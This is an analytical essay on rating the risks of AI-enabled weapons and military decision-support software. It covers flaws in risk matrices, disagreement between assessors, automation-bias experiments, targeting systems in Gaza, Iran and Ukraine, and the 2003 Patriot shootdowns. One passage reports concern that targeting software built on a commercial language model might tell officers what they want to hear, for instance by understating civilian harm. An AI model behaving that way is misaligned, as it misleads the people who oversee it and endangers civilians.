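| Hazard | Severity | Probability | Size | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and common | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Middling | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.140 | Low |
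| Severe and rare | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

The largest risk has the lowest rating, and the ratings are reversed along the rest of the line too, since every hazard rated Medium has a risk below 0.125 and every hazard rated Low has a risk of at least 0.125. Suppose an army uses the ratings to pick the worse of two random hazards from this line, and tosses a coin when the ratings are equal. If severities are spread evenly along the line, it would be right 28% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignored the matrix and always tossed a coin.

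Real hazards seldom fall on such a line. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a larger matrix on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood, using data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, where −1 would mean they always move in opposite directions. The matrix still ranked the real infections correctly, although its Low level covered a thousandfold range of risk. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added four hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the problem had limited practical scope and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

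This is somewhat reassuring, but only two of the 12 infections ranked above Low, so there were few opportunities for ranking errors. The researchers also estimated the severity figures using their own judgement, in powers of ten.

### Testing the US military matrix

MIL-STD-882E gives example probability ranges, so Cox's conditions can be applied to the Pentagon's matrix by measuring each risk as an expected financial loss. The smallest High risk is a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $10,000. The largest Low risk is a chance of almost 1 in 100 of losing almost $100,000, an expected loss of just under $1,000. The matrix meets weak consistency because every High risk is more than ten times as large as any Low risk. It also meets betweenness, since no Low cell touches a High one, even at a corner.

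It fails consistent colouring, because most of its lowest probability row ranks as Medium. These two hazards are invented:

| Hazard | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A power surge destroys the drone's camera | 1 in 2 million | $500,000 | $0.25 | Medium |
| A hard landing breaks the drone's legs | 1 in 125 | $80,000 | $640 | Low |

A manager who paid for repairs in order of rating would deal with the 25-cent risk first.

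One defence of this ranking is that expected loss is the wrong measure. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that risk also depends on how the decision-maker feels about each outcome, and a ministry may dread one large loss more than many small ones. But this would justify the ranking only if the ministry considered losing $500,000 at least 16,000 times as bad as losing $80,000.

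The matrix also gives the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Suppose that, over a drone's life, its battery has a 1-in-a-million chance of killing a technician, and its recogniser has a 1-in-2,000 chance of causing an attack that kills an ambulance crew of two. The expected deaths are 0.000001 and 0.001, a thousandfold difference. Both hazards are Catastrophic and Remote, so both rank as Serious, and the standard itself provides no basis for fixing the recogniser first.

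Another of Cox's examples, which Krisper retells, uses an earlier version of the standard, MIL-STD-882C. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. Another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both kinds of spill arguably count as Frequent, but the 10-pound spill is more severe, so the machine that spills less fuel in total is rated High and the other Medium. In the current version, the 10-pound spill would be rated Serious if its damage counts as Marginal, and the small spills would still be Medium. The ranking is reversed because engineers rate severity per event. An assessor could remove the reversal by treating a week of small spills as one event. An assessor could also lower the rating of a large harm by splitting it into many small ones.

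Local changes to a risk matrix can introduce faults that the original lacks. The Air Force test centre AEDC treats all the standard's Medium risks as Low. If its other definitions match the standard's, AEDC rates a 90% chance of losing $90,000 as Low, an expected loss of $81,000, but still rates a 1-in-500 chance of losing $10 million as High, an expected loss of $20,000. AEDC's version would therefore break weak consistency, which the Pentagon's matrix meets.

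### Testing the proposed grid for autonomous weapons

In the grid that Blanchard and colleagues propose for autonomous weapons, a "serious" harm is rated Negligible at likelihoods up to 0.2 and High from 0.2 to 0.6. An assessor who revises an estimate from 19% to 21% therefore raises the rating two levels, skipping Low, although hardly anyone could defend so fine a distinction between two guesses. At exactly 0.2 the harm could get either rating, because the columns share that boundary.

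The grid technically satisfies betweenness, which forbids only a jump from the bottom level to the top, here Extreme. But the condition is meant to prevent a small change in the facts from greatly changing the rating, which this grid still allows.

Blanchard and colleagues attach no numbers to their severity words, and whether their method ranks risks correctly depends on what those words mean. Suppose that a light harm is one death, a moderate one 10, a serious one 100 and a major one 1,000. A weapon with a 19% chance of killing 100 people then ranks as Negligible, with 19 expected deaths. A weapon with a 61% chance of killing one person ranks as High, with 0.61 expected deaths, so a regulator who followed the ratings would restrict this weapon and ignore the first.

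Changing one cell from Negligible to Low would remove the two-level jump but not this reversal. The main fault is that the first column, where most weapons would fall, is too wide. Splitting it into bands such as 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would help much more.

### Rankings that change with the scale

Two Pentagon documents use "unlikely" for very different probabilities. In the voluntary DAGR guide, it means a 21–50% chance. MIL-STD-882E describes its Remote level as "unlikely, but possible", and its example ranges put that level below 1 in 1,000. The guide's minimum for "unlikely" is therefore more than 200 times the standard's maximum.

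Differences in probability bands can reverse a ranking. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) lists the military probability levels alongside a five-level NASA scale whose lowest level, "not likely", runs up to 20%. The table below keeps the Pentagon's matrix and changes only the probability bands.

| Hazard | With the military example ranges | With NASA's bands |
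|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a death | High | Medium |
| 65% chance of an injury that costs a day's work | Serious | Serious |

The possible death ranks first under the military ranges, but the injury ranks first under NASA's bands, even though the hazards and the assessor's beliefs about them are the same in both columns.

The order of risks also depends on how the ranks are combined. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix that scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4. The printed scores are weighted sums, 0.4 times likelihood plus 0.6 times consequence, although Wall describes them as products. A catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8, and a negligible harm that is almost certain scores 2.6. If the Army multiplied the ranks instead, the scores would be 4 and 5, and the negligible harm would rank higher. Wall found no stated reason for the numbers or the weights.

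Rounding can have the same effect. In an example of Krisper's, a car leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The frequency scale has ranks for monthly and yearly events but none for twice a year. If the assessor calls the plane's leak yearly, the plane scores 4 and the car 6. If the assessor calls it monthly, the plane scores 8. The plane actually leaks 200 litres a year and the car 26. (Krisper gives the car's total as about 100 litres, which does not match half a litre a week.)

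### Whether assessors agree

All these calculations assume that assessors have correct information and read the scale in the same way. *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment* describes a direct test of matrix-based methods from workplace safety, in which three groups of analysts rated risks in airbag production. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was below 0.6 in most cases, both for the final risk level and for the judgements behind it. Researchers commonly want about 0.8 before they rely on such ratings.

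Individual analysts were also inconsistent when they rated the same risks again later, with alpha again mostly below 0.6. Differences in training or information between analysts cannot explain this inconsistency. The priorities for repair therefore depended on who did the assessment and when.

One likely cause of inconsistent ratings is the wording of the categories. Wall cites research in which people attach very different meanings to the names of probability categories, although he gives no sample sizes. He adds that people tend to treat chances below about 5% as if they were zero. This would be especially harmful for weapons, because chances of 1 in 25 and 1 in 25,000 could both be treated as zero. Krisper mentions that people also avoid the ends of a scale. An assessor who avoids "catastrophic" could lower a rating for reasons unrelated to the drone.

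In its description of the risk matrix, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, the International Organization for Standardization warns of "significant variation between raters". Allied forces could face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Solli and Borrie (2025), in *Interoperability Challenges in NATO's Risk Management*, write that it is largely unexplored whether NATO members' risk procedures and concepts work together. For example, a Dutch commander who receives a drone that an ally rated "medium" risk may not know what the ally meant by "medium".

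No published study appears to have tested whether independent assessors give the same AI-enabled weapon the same rating. The evidence for civil AI is not much better. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 16 frameworks from governments, companies and other organisations and considered it unclear how effective they are at assessing or reducing risk. The airbag results may not apply exactly to AI-enabled weapons, but there is little reason to expect assessors to agree more about a neural network in a war than about a factory task that analysts can watch.

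Assessors with the same training may share the same mistakes, so better agreement would not by itself make their ratings correct. Johnson warns in *The Paradoxes of Military Risk Assessment* that an enemy could exploit systematic biases in how US forces assess risk. For example, if every assessor underrates the danger of decoys, their ratings may agree, but an enemy could exploit the shared error by using decoys.

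### The case for keeping matrices

Defenders of risk matrices often value the discussion a matrix prompts more than the ratings it produces. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk management practitioner, says that a matrix gets people talking, keeps a workshop on track and draws attention to the highest priorities. An engineer who says "remote" and a pilot who says "probable" will at least find out that they disagree, and one may know something relevant, such as the effects of dust, that the other does not. In a reply to Cox, Talbot accepts most of Cox's findings within their scope but compares them to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which does not show how people use the drug. A team that knows its hazards well may notice an absurd rating and correct it.

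This is a good defence of a matrix used in a workshop. It is weaker when the rating has consequences by itself, such as when it determines which official may accept a risk, because the official sees the word "Medium" without hearing the discussion. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk software, even argues that debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 wastes time that a team could spend on accident scenarios and on checking that the critical controls work.

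Designers can remove some of the faults by following Cox's layouts, using probability bands with the same ratio between their upper and lower limits, and testing the result of any merged levels. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* tells designers to make each axis span every outcome considered possible, usually in three to eight bands. Using more bands narrows the range of risks within each one but gives assessors more boundaries to disagree about.

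Continuous scales remove the sudden jump between cells. If assessors plot each hazard as a point or a smudge instead of choosing a cell, estimates of 19% and 21% land almost in the same place. Blanchard and colleagues mention this option but note that it leaves the meaning of the consequences ambiguous. Their grades for strong, medium and weak knowledge could also help explain disagreements, because two assessors may have different evidence rather than different standards.

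Precise numbers can also create false confidence. War on the Rocks cites the bond models of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, and the risk calculations of investment banks before the financial crisis. Risk officers gave boards highly specific estimates, and financiers convinced themselves that they understood the markets. A general who reads that a weapon has a 0.4% error rate may likewise stop asking questions that the word "medium" would have prompted. The example is a stronger argument against hiding uncertainty than against using numbers, since a range from 0.1% to 5% would show the general how uncertain the estimate is more clearly than either the single figure or the word.

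### Which faults belong to which method

Removing the numbers from a matrix does not prevent the errors Cox describes, and it makes them harder to find. Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, argues that scales made only of words still imply an underlying numerical scale. If "occasional" does not mean more often than "remote", the rows have no order.

Ratings by class, such as Panwar's hierarchy, have no probability axis, so Cox's theorem does not apply to them directly. They still put very different dangers at the same level, and they can rank a small weapon above one that would kill far more people. Assessors who can inspect the software can agree on features more easily than on likelihoods, but nobody has measured that agreement either. Panwar gave two identically coded drones different levels.

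Krisper would replace matrices with numerical methods, but concedes that with any method an assessor can overlook a hazard and someone must choose the threshold for action.

| Fault | Matrix | Class rating | Numerical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different risks get the same result | Yes | Yes | Only if someone rounds it |
| A smaller risk can outrank a larger one even when every input is correct | Yes | Yes | No |
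| Jumps at the boundary between bands | Yes | When a feature changes | Only at the threshold for action |
| Assessors read the words differently | Yes | Less often, if they can check the features | No, though they may disagree on the figure |
| Biased or missing evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overlooked hazards | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row gives the strongest argument for numbers. Better evidence cannot fix a wrong order caused by a matrix's layout, but a wrong order from numerical estimates always comes from a wrong input, which more testing can correct. This advantage is mostly theoretical when the inputs are little more than guesses. If experts' estimates for two weapons each span a factor of 100 and overlap, multiplying the figures will not show which weapon is more dangerous. A coarse rating that separates clearly grave hazards from trivial ones may then be about as much as anyone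 can justify.

### How to settle the question

Armed forces could measure agreement now by giving 20 assessors from different organisations the same files on 30 systems and having them rate each system independently. Some assessors would use a matrix, some a class rating and some numerical ranges. Six months later, they would rate the systems again in a different order. The results would show how much the ratings depend on the system and how much on the assessor.

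The US Army has run a similar exercise on another pair of scales, which rate the reliability of a source and the accuracy of its information. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, 37 intelligence officers completed a set of tasks twice. One task was to compare 100 pairs of reports with different reliability and accuracy ratings. The exercise could easily be adapted to use descriptions of hazards instead of reports.

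Accuracy takes longer to test because the assessors' ratings must stay sealed until the systems have been in use. Investigators would then compare the ratings with each system's failures per mission, adjusting for the controls on that system.

Serious failures may be too rare to show clearly whether ratings rank risks correctly. Suppose two weapons each carry out 10,000 attacks, and one hits the wrong target once in 2,000 attacks and the other once in 4,000. The first would hit the wrong target about five times and the second two or three times. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. Near misses, such as an operator calling off an attack on an ambulance, would provide many more cases, but only if crews report them.

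## Whether decision-support systems deserve a lower rating than weapons

Panwar's hierarchy ranks every decision-support system below every weapon because a person decides whether to act on the software's output. If the software mistakes an ambulance for a military truck, an officer can still refuse the target, whereas an autonomous weapon that made the same mistake would attack the ambulance.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call decision-support software a neglected source of military risk. They argue that by the time an officer approves or rejects a target, the software has already influenced which targets the officer sees and in what order. In their example, the same system also suggests the munition and estimates the harm to nearby civilians, so one error could distort both the case for an attack and the estimate of civilian harm. They want the Pentagon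 to extend Directive 3000.09 to such software, name one person as accountable for each attack that relies on AI-generated targets, and require legal reviews of the software.

### What a human check is worth

Suppose targeting software recommends 10,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and an officer who reviews them all misses one wrong target in a hundred. If the officer's mistakes are independent of the software's, the chance that a recommendation is wrong and the officer misses it is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If the officer instead trusts the software and accepts 90% of its wrong recommendations, the chance rises to 0.01 × 0.9, or 90 in 10,000.

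| Reviewer | Share of wrong outputs accepted | Wrong targets approved per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and independent | 1% | 1 |
| Careful half the time, deferential otherwise | 45.5% | About 46 |
| Deferential | 90% | 90 |
| None | 100% | 100 |

A careful, independent reviewer removes 99% of a decision-support system's errors, which would justify a much lower rating. A deferential reviewer removes only 10%, which would seldom change the rating because each probability band in MIL-STD-882E spans a factor of ten or more.

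To check a system's recommendation independently, an officer needs information beyond the dusty picture the system used. An officer who can also radio a scout near the road has a better chance of noticing an ambulance there.

The number of recommendations also matters. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, contrasts a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose 5% of the human team's targets are wrong, or five a year. At the error rates above, the software and a deferential officer would approve about 164 wrong targets a year, even though their error rate per target is less than a fifth of the human team's. The software and a careful, independent officer would approve about two.

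### Direct and indirect risk

Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describe the risk from an autonomous weapon as direct and the risk from decision support as indirect. A false identification by decision-support software does harm only if a person believes and acts on it. The two therefore need different safeguards. For a weapon, an army can limit the targets, area and duration in advance and keep a means of stopping it. For decision support, the user has to be able to challenge, correct or disregard the output.

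The risk from decision-support software is indirect, but it can still be large because an early mistake can affect many later decisions. A weapon selects and attacks targets during a mission, while decision-support software may also be used beforehand to draw up the target list and afterwards to assess the damage. Blanchard and Bruun also point out that such software is designed to simplify the picture of the battlefield by filtering out detail. In the worst case they describe, speed and automation bias turn decision support into a de facto autonomous weapon, because the operator passively approves whatever it recommends.

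Three kinds of circumstance can affect the risk from both decision-support systems and weapons. The first is the operating conditions, such as how many civilians are nearby. The second is what the system connects to, since software that sends targets directly to a gun gives people less chance to reconsider. The third is the rules about who may authorise which actions. An assessor could examine all three without first deciding whether the system is a weapon.

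Classing a system as decision support rather than a weapon matters legally. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear how far this duty covers decision support. The legal scholar Tal Mimran, quoted by AFCEA, calls Israel's Gospel targeting software "neither a weapon nor a decision-making system", but considers it a means of warfare. On that view, the software could get a lower risk rating than a weapon and still need a legal review.

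### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. When the advice came from an AI, the probability of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background in AI, and 16% for those with the most.

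These figures suggest that a little knowledge makes people more willing to follow AI, but following it was not always a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to want advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The results below come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a visual guide.

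| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong (95% interval) | 8.3% (4.4% to 12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI's advice. They also responded to a sensible reason for trusting advice, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested.

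However, the switching rates understate how many wrong outputs such reviewers would let through, because someone whose first answer was already wrong could agree with the AI without switching. If cadets' first answers were wrong as often as in the practice rounds, they would accept about 31% of the AI's errors, 23% because they had made the same mistake and 8% because they switched to the AI's answer. The same estimate for the public is about 66%. Both figures are rough, partly because the practice rounds had no time limit. At the cadets' rate, reviewers would let through 31 wrong targets among the 10,000, which is much better than 90 but far from one. Most of those errors would come from misreading the aircraft, so training against automation bias alone would not remove them.

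Kahn and colleagues also report that participants rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They count such rejections in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's. These figures look too high, because the cadet total of 516 trials is close to the number of easy rounds with any AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct answer and the cadet kept it.

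In both experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time and nobody's life depended on the answer, so neither resembles months of work with reliable software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software could therefore weaken the human check, because an officer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row may examine the next one less carefully than a cadet in a 12-minute survey.

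Participants in other military samples were more sceptical. *Black Box Warfare* (2026; abstract reprinted in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, says participants approved strikes more readily when information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

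This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to machines. It is weaker evidence on whether they catch errors, because a reviewer can approve fewer AI recommendations without rejecting the ones that are wrong. The extra detail may also have made people more willing to approve both good and bad recommendations. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

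Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to judge descriptions of AI systems with different features. The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. However, the survey measured their attitudes, not what they do with a queue of targets in front of them.

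In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had people decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, some of which included software that labelled the objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes. This result may not apply to targeting in which an officer at headquarters reviews a suspect's phone records, because the officer has no comparable view of the person.

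### The Vincennes and the Patriot

A human reviewer can also introduce errors. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly classified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement.

The table of reviewers above leaves out cases where crews overrule a correct label. Suppose a system correctly labels 9,900 of 10,000 airliners. If crews overrule 1% of those correct labels, they endanger 99 airliners, almost as many as the 100 the system mislabelled. An assessor who treats the human only as a safeguard would miss those 99.

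Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in the Patriot air-defence system. Errors in its automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. They also blame established practice, which favoured the automated settings. Crews that follow such a practice may be doing what the army trained them to do, so testing individual crew members' vigilance would not reveal the problem.

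### Competing accounts of Gaza

Israel's air force used to run out of known targets after a few weeks of fighting, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI. The military set up a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts to build a bank of targets in advance. Media and military sources say it uses AI to generate targets much faster than analysts could. One system, Gospel, recommends targets, and another, Lavender, searches large databases for suspected combatants. Blanchard and Bruun describe a third system, "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a particular place.

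Critics say human review of these targets was often nominal. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage a reader quoted on Schneier's blog, says that Lavender generated more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war and that many operators reportedly approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), David Kovar, a specialist with US defence contracts, says that Israel was not really using people to check whether the targets were legitimate.

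According to the legal journal JUSTICE, the Israeli military's position is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Its procedures include steps to confirm that a target is military and to minimise collateral damage. JUSTICE also describes Gospel as supporting human judgement, not replacing it.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports that decisions were made within seconds were probably wrong. They attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warns that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. If commanders set the threshold too low, even an attentive reviewer who follows it will approve many wrong targets.

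The two accounts are partly about different things. A commander can make every final decision, as the military says, and still spend too little time on each. Records of how long commanders spent on each target and what share they rejected would be better evidence than either side's general description.

The reported number of targets does not by itself explain a 20-second review. Reviewing 37,000 targets for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, which 50 officers working eight hours a day could finish in about a month. An army with the resources to carry out the strikes could probably staff these longer reviews if it accepted the delay.

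### Iran and Ukraine

In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues say it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days and helped the United States attack thousands of targets quickly. Earlier, a US unit of 20 people using Maven had matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. Some of the people such software replaces might have noticed mistakes.

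Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that Maven reportedly includes Anthropic's language model Claude, and they worry that commercial models may not have been tested enough for this use. One failure they consider plausible is that the software gives officers the answers they want, for instance by understating civilian harm. An officer who hopes to approve a strike would have trouble catching that error.

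During the campaign, an attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school killed more than 150 people, most of them girls. Press reports suggested that the targeting relied on old satellite images from when a military facility stood near the site. Whether AI contributed is unconfirmed. But if reviewers checked the target against the same images, even a careful review would not have helped.

Ukraine uses systems such as Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield sensor data and produce recommendations. With these systems, as with Maven, an army can depend on AI for much of its targeting without fielding any autonomous weapons.

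### More destruction without more errors

Shereshevsky considers the volume of targets a deeper problem than automation bias. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require armies to attack them all. In the past, armies often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. He and Yuval Shany argue that software removes some of this restraint, so an army could cause far more destruction without breaking the law.

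One possible remedy is to presume a software-assisted strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical and that armies in a bitter urban war might cause as much destruction without the software.

If he is right, even a perfect reviewer would not remove the risk. The reviewer would correctly confirm that each target was lawful, but the army would still attack more targets. Panwar's hierarchy mainly covers malfunction and other unintended behaviour, so its ratings would not reflect this effect.

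### When human review works

Defenders of a lower rating can reply that people do catch errors when they have enough time, training and independent information. The results from West Point and Australia give this some support. The Red Cross observations in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* mention "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. RUSI recommends confirming an AI identification through other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources.

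Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology advises commanders to ask whether the software has a clear scope, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how well the person and the machine work together. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) illustrate the question of scope with software that finds flooded buildings in aerial images. If it was trained on Houston, it might not work in Germany, where the landscape looks different. They also warn that officers may be tempted to use a general-purpose chatbot for tasks on which nobody has tested it.

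CSET recommends five measures:

- set the times, places and conditions in which units may use the software;
- train operators, with formal qualifications for those involved in lethal operations;
- recertify units regularly;
- appoint an officer in each unit who is responsible for AI risks;
- record software faults and user mistakes.

These measures would make a human check more reliable, but an assessor who gives a low rating because of that check is assuming they are already in place. The assessor cannot assume that a unit has trained its operators or recertified its software just because a person has to press a button.

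Even a well-trained reviewer who looks for errors may be unable to find them in some systems' output. The Red Cross observations describe software that merges several analyses into one output and lets the user only approve or reject it. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide on AI-derived targets that he cannot fully audit but must answer for.

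### What the rating should depend on

The label "weapon" is a poor basis for rating weapons higher than decision-support systems. A better method would start with the rating the software would receive if every recommendation led to an attack. Assessors would then lower that rating only as far as evidence about the reviewers justified, taking into account how many targets the software produces.

Armies could collect that evidence by adding known wrong targets to exercises and counting how many the reviewers approve. If reviewers approved none of 300, that would suggest they accept at most about 1% of wrong targets. A few dozen wrong targets would be enough to distinguish careful reviewers from deferential ones. The exercises would have to match the pace of real operations and give reviewers only the information they would have in war. They should also include correct warnings that a target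 is civilian, to see how often reviewers overrule them.

The same targeting software could then receive different ratings in different uses:

| Use | Time and volume | Reviewer's information | Rating compared with an autonomous weapon that makes the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack on one bridge | Several days, one target | New pictures and reports from scouts | Much lower |
| Listing suspected fighters | Minutes each, 50 a day | The database that the software used | About the same, unless tests show that reviewers catch errors |
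| Warning a ship of an incoming missile | Seconds | The same radar | About the same |

Panwar's order would still be right for many systems, including most planning tools that officers use slowly and check against other sources. But in his hierarchy, decision support can never rank above a weapon, even where a higher rating would make more sense. An autonomous drone that attacks radars in an empty desert may endanger fewer civilians than software that recommends hundreds of targets a week in a crowded city, even if an officer approves every target.

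## Whether ratings can capture hazards that emerge from interaction

Assessors usually rate one system at a time, but militaries use many together, so a rating can miss emergent hazards, which come from interaction. These hazards have at least four sources: coupling among one side's systems, swarm behaviour, reaction loops between adversaries, and change after fielding.

### How interaction creates hazards

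Two systems are coupled when one affects what the other does or can do. Suppose a convoy carries a jammer against enemy drones, and a nearby unit launches a loitering munition whose operator can call off an attack by radio. The jammer blocks the enemy's drones as designed, but it also blocks the operator's order to spare an ambulance. Both systems had passed their tests because nobody had tested them together.

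The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of systems. Ten systems have

$$\binom{10}{2} = \frac{10 \times 9}{2} = 45 \text{ pairs and } \binom{10}{3} = \frac{10 \times 9 \times 8}{6} = 120 \text{ triples}$$

A hazard log usually lists items one at a time, so a jammer and a munition would each have an entry, but the pair might have none. Twenty systems have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Most pairs are harmless, since a program that orders spare parts has little effect on a radar, but someone has to look at a pair before dismissing it. If each of the 45 pairs among ten systems had an independent 1% chance of creating a serious hazard, the chance that at least one did would be 36%.

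A swarm's behaviour depends on how its members respond to each other. Suppose 20 drones fly over a road, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking a particular ambulance for an army truck. If the whole swarm attacks whatever any one drone marks, the chance of an attack is 18%. If at least three drones have to agree, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Both figures assume that the drones make mistakes independently. If identical software makes every drone mislabel the ambulance, requiring agreement doesn't prevent the attack. Testing a single drone would find a 1% error rate in all these cases, so it can't show how likely the swarm is to attack.

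Identical software can also make agents crowd together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine AI agents choosing between an option with room for six jobs and another with room for two. In one condition, the agents shared a record of earlier success, and all nine chose the larger option in all 24 runs, so they completed six jobs when eight were possible. Interceptors that all chose the same incoming missile would fail in a similar way.

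Reaction loops form when each side's system responds to the other's. If each side answers the last move with 1.2 times the force, the force grows about sixfold after ten moves. If the factor is 0.8, the force shrinks to about a tenth. When the sides have different factors, the product of the two determines whether the force grows or shrinks. For example, if one side answers with 1.5 times the force and the other with 0.8, each full exchange multiplies the force by 1.2, so the crisis escalates even though one side always responds with less force than it received. Neither side can calculate this product from its own system alone.

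Changes after fielding can make a once-correct assessment wrong. Updating one of ten systems affects nine pairs and 36 triples of systems, and adding an eleventh creates ten new pairs and 45 new triples. Crews also develop habits, and enemies learn. Sometimes only the surroundings change, as when the United States took its Patriot air-defence system to Iraq in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

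The US-led coalition deployed about 60 Patriot units in the 2003 war, mainly against Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But Patriots also destroyed two allied aircraft, killing three crew members.

The first was a British Tornado, which a US battery shot down over Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) details the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

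The Tornado was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq when the Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's normal descent met the computer's criteria, which were broad because Patriots have to recognise many countries' missiles. The battery's crew could not see the aircraft itself. A Patriot control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

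The battery also queried the aircraft with its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which asks for a coded reply, but received none. The board deduced that the Tornado's IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit might not have displayed. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted set of codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had no data link to battalion headquarters and relied on a radio relay through another battery. The missing link kept the crew from seeing the full air picture and probably made the codes harder to obtain.

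The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise a false alarm. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. The board found that the computer might have reclassified the target if the crew had waited. It also thought the Tornado might have taken a different route if the planners of the approach procedures had considered where the Patriots were.

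Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The board found no fault with the soldiers who fired. Only the Tornado's IFF seems to have broken, and the board inferred that fault from the missing reply. Most of the other causes were design choices, rules and shortages that had done no harm on their own.

The Register (2004) reported that on 2 April two Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board attributes the two shootdowns to misclassification, one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

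The Defense Science Board found three general shortfalls:

- The encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The investigators were puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.
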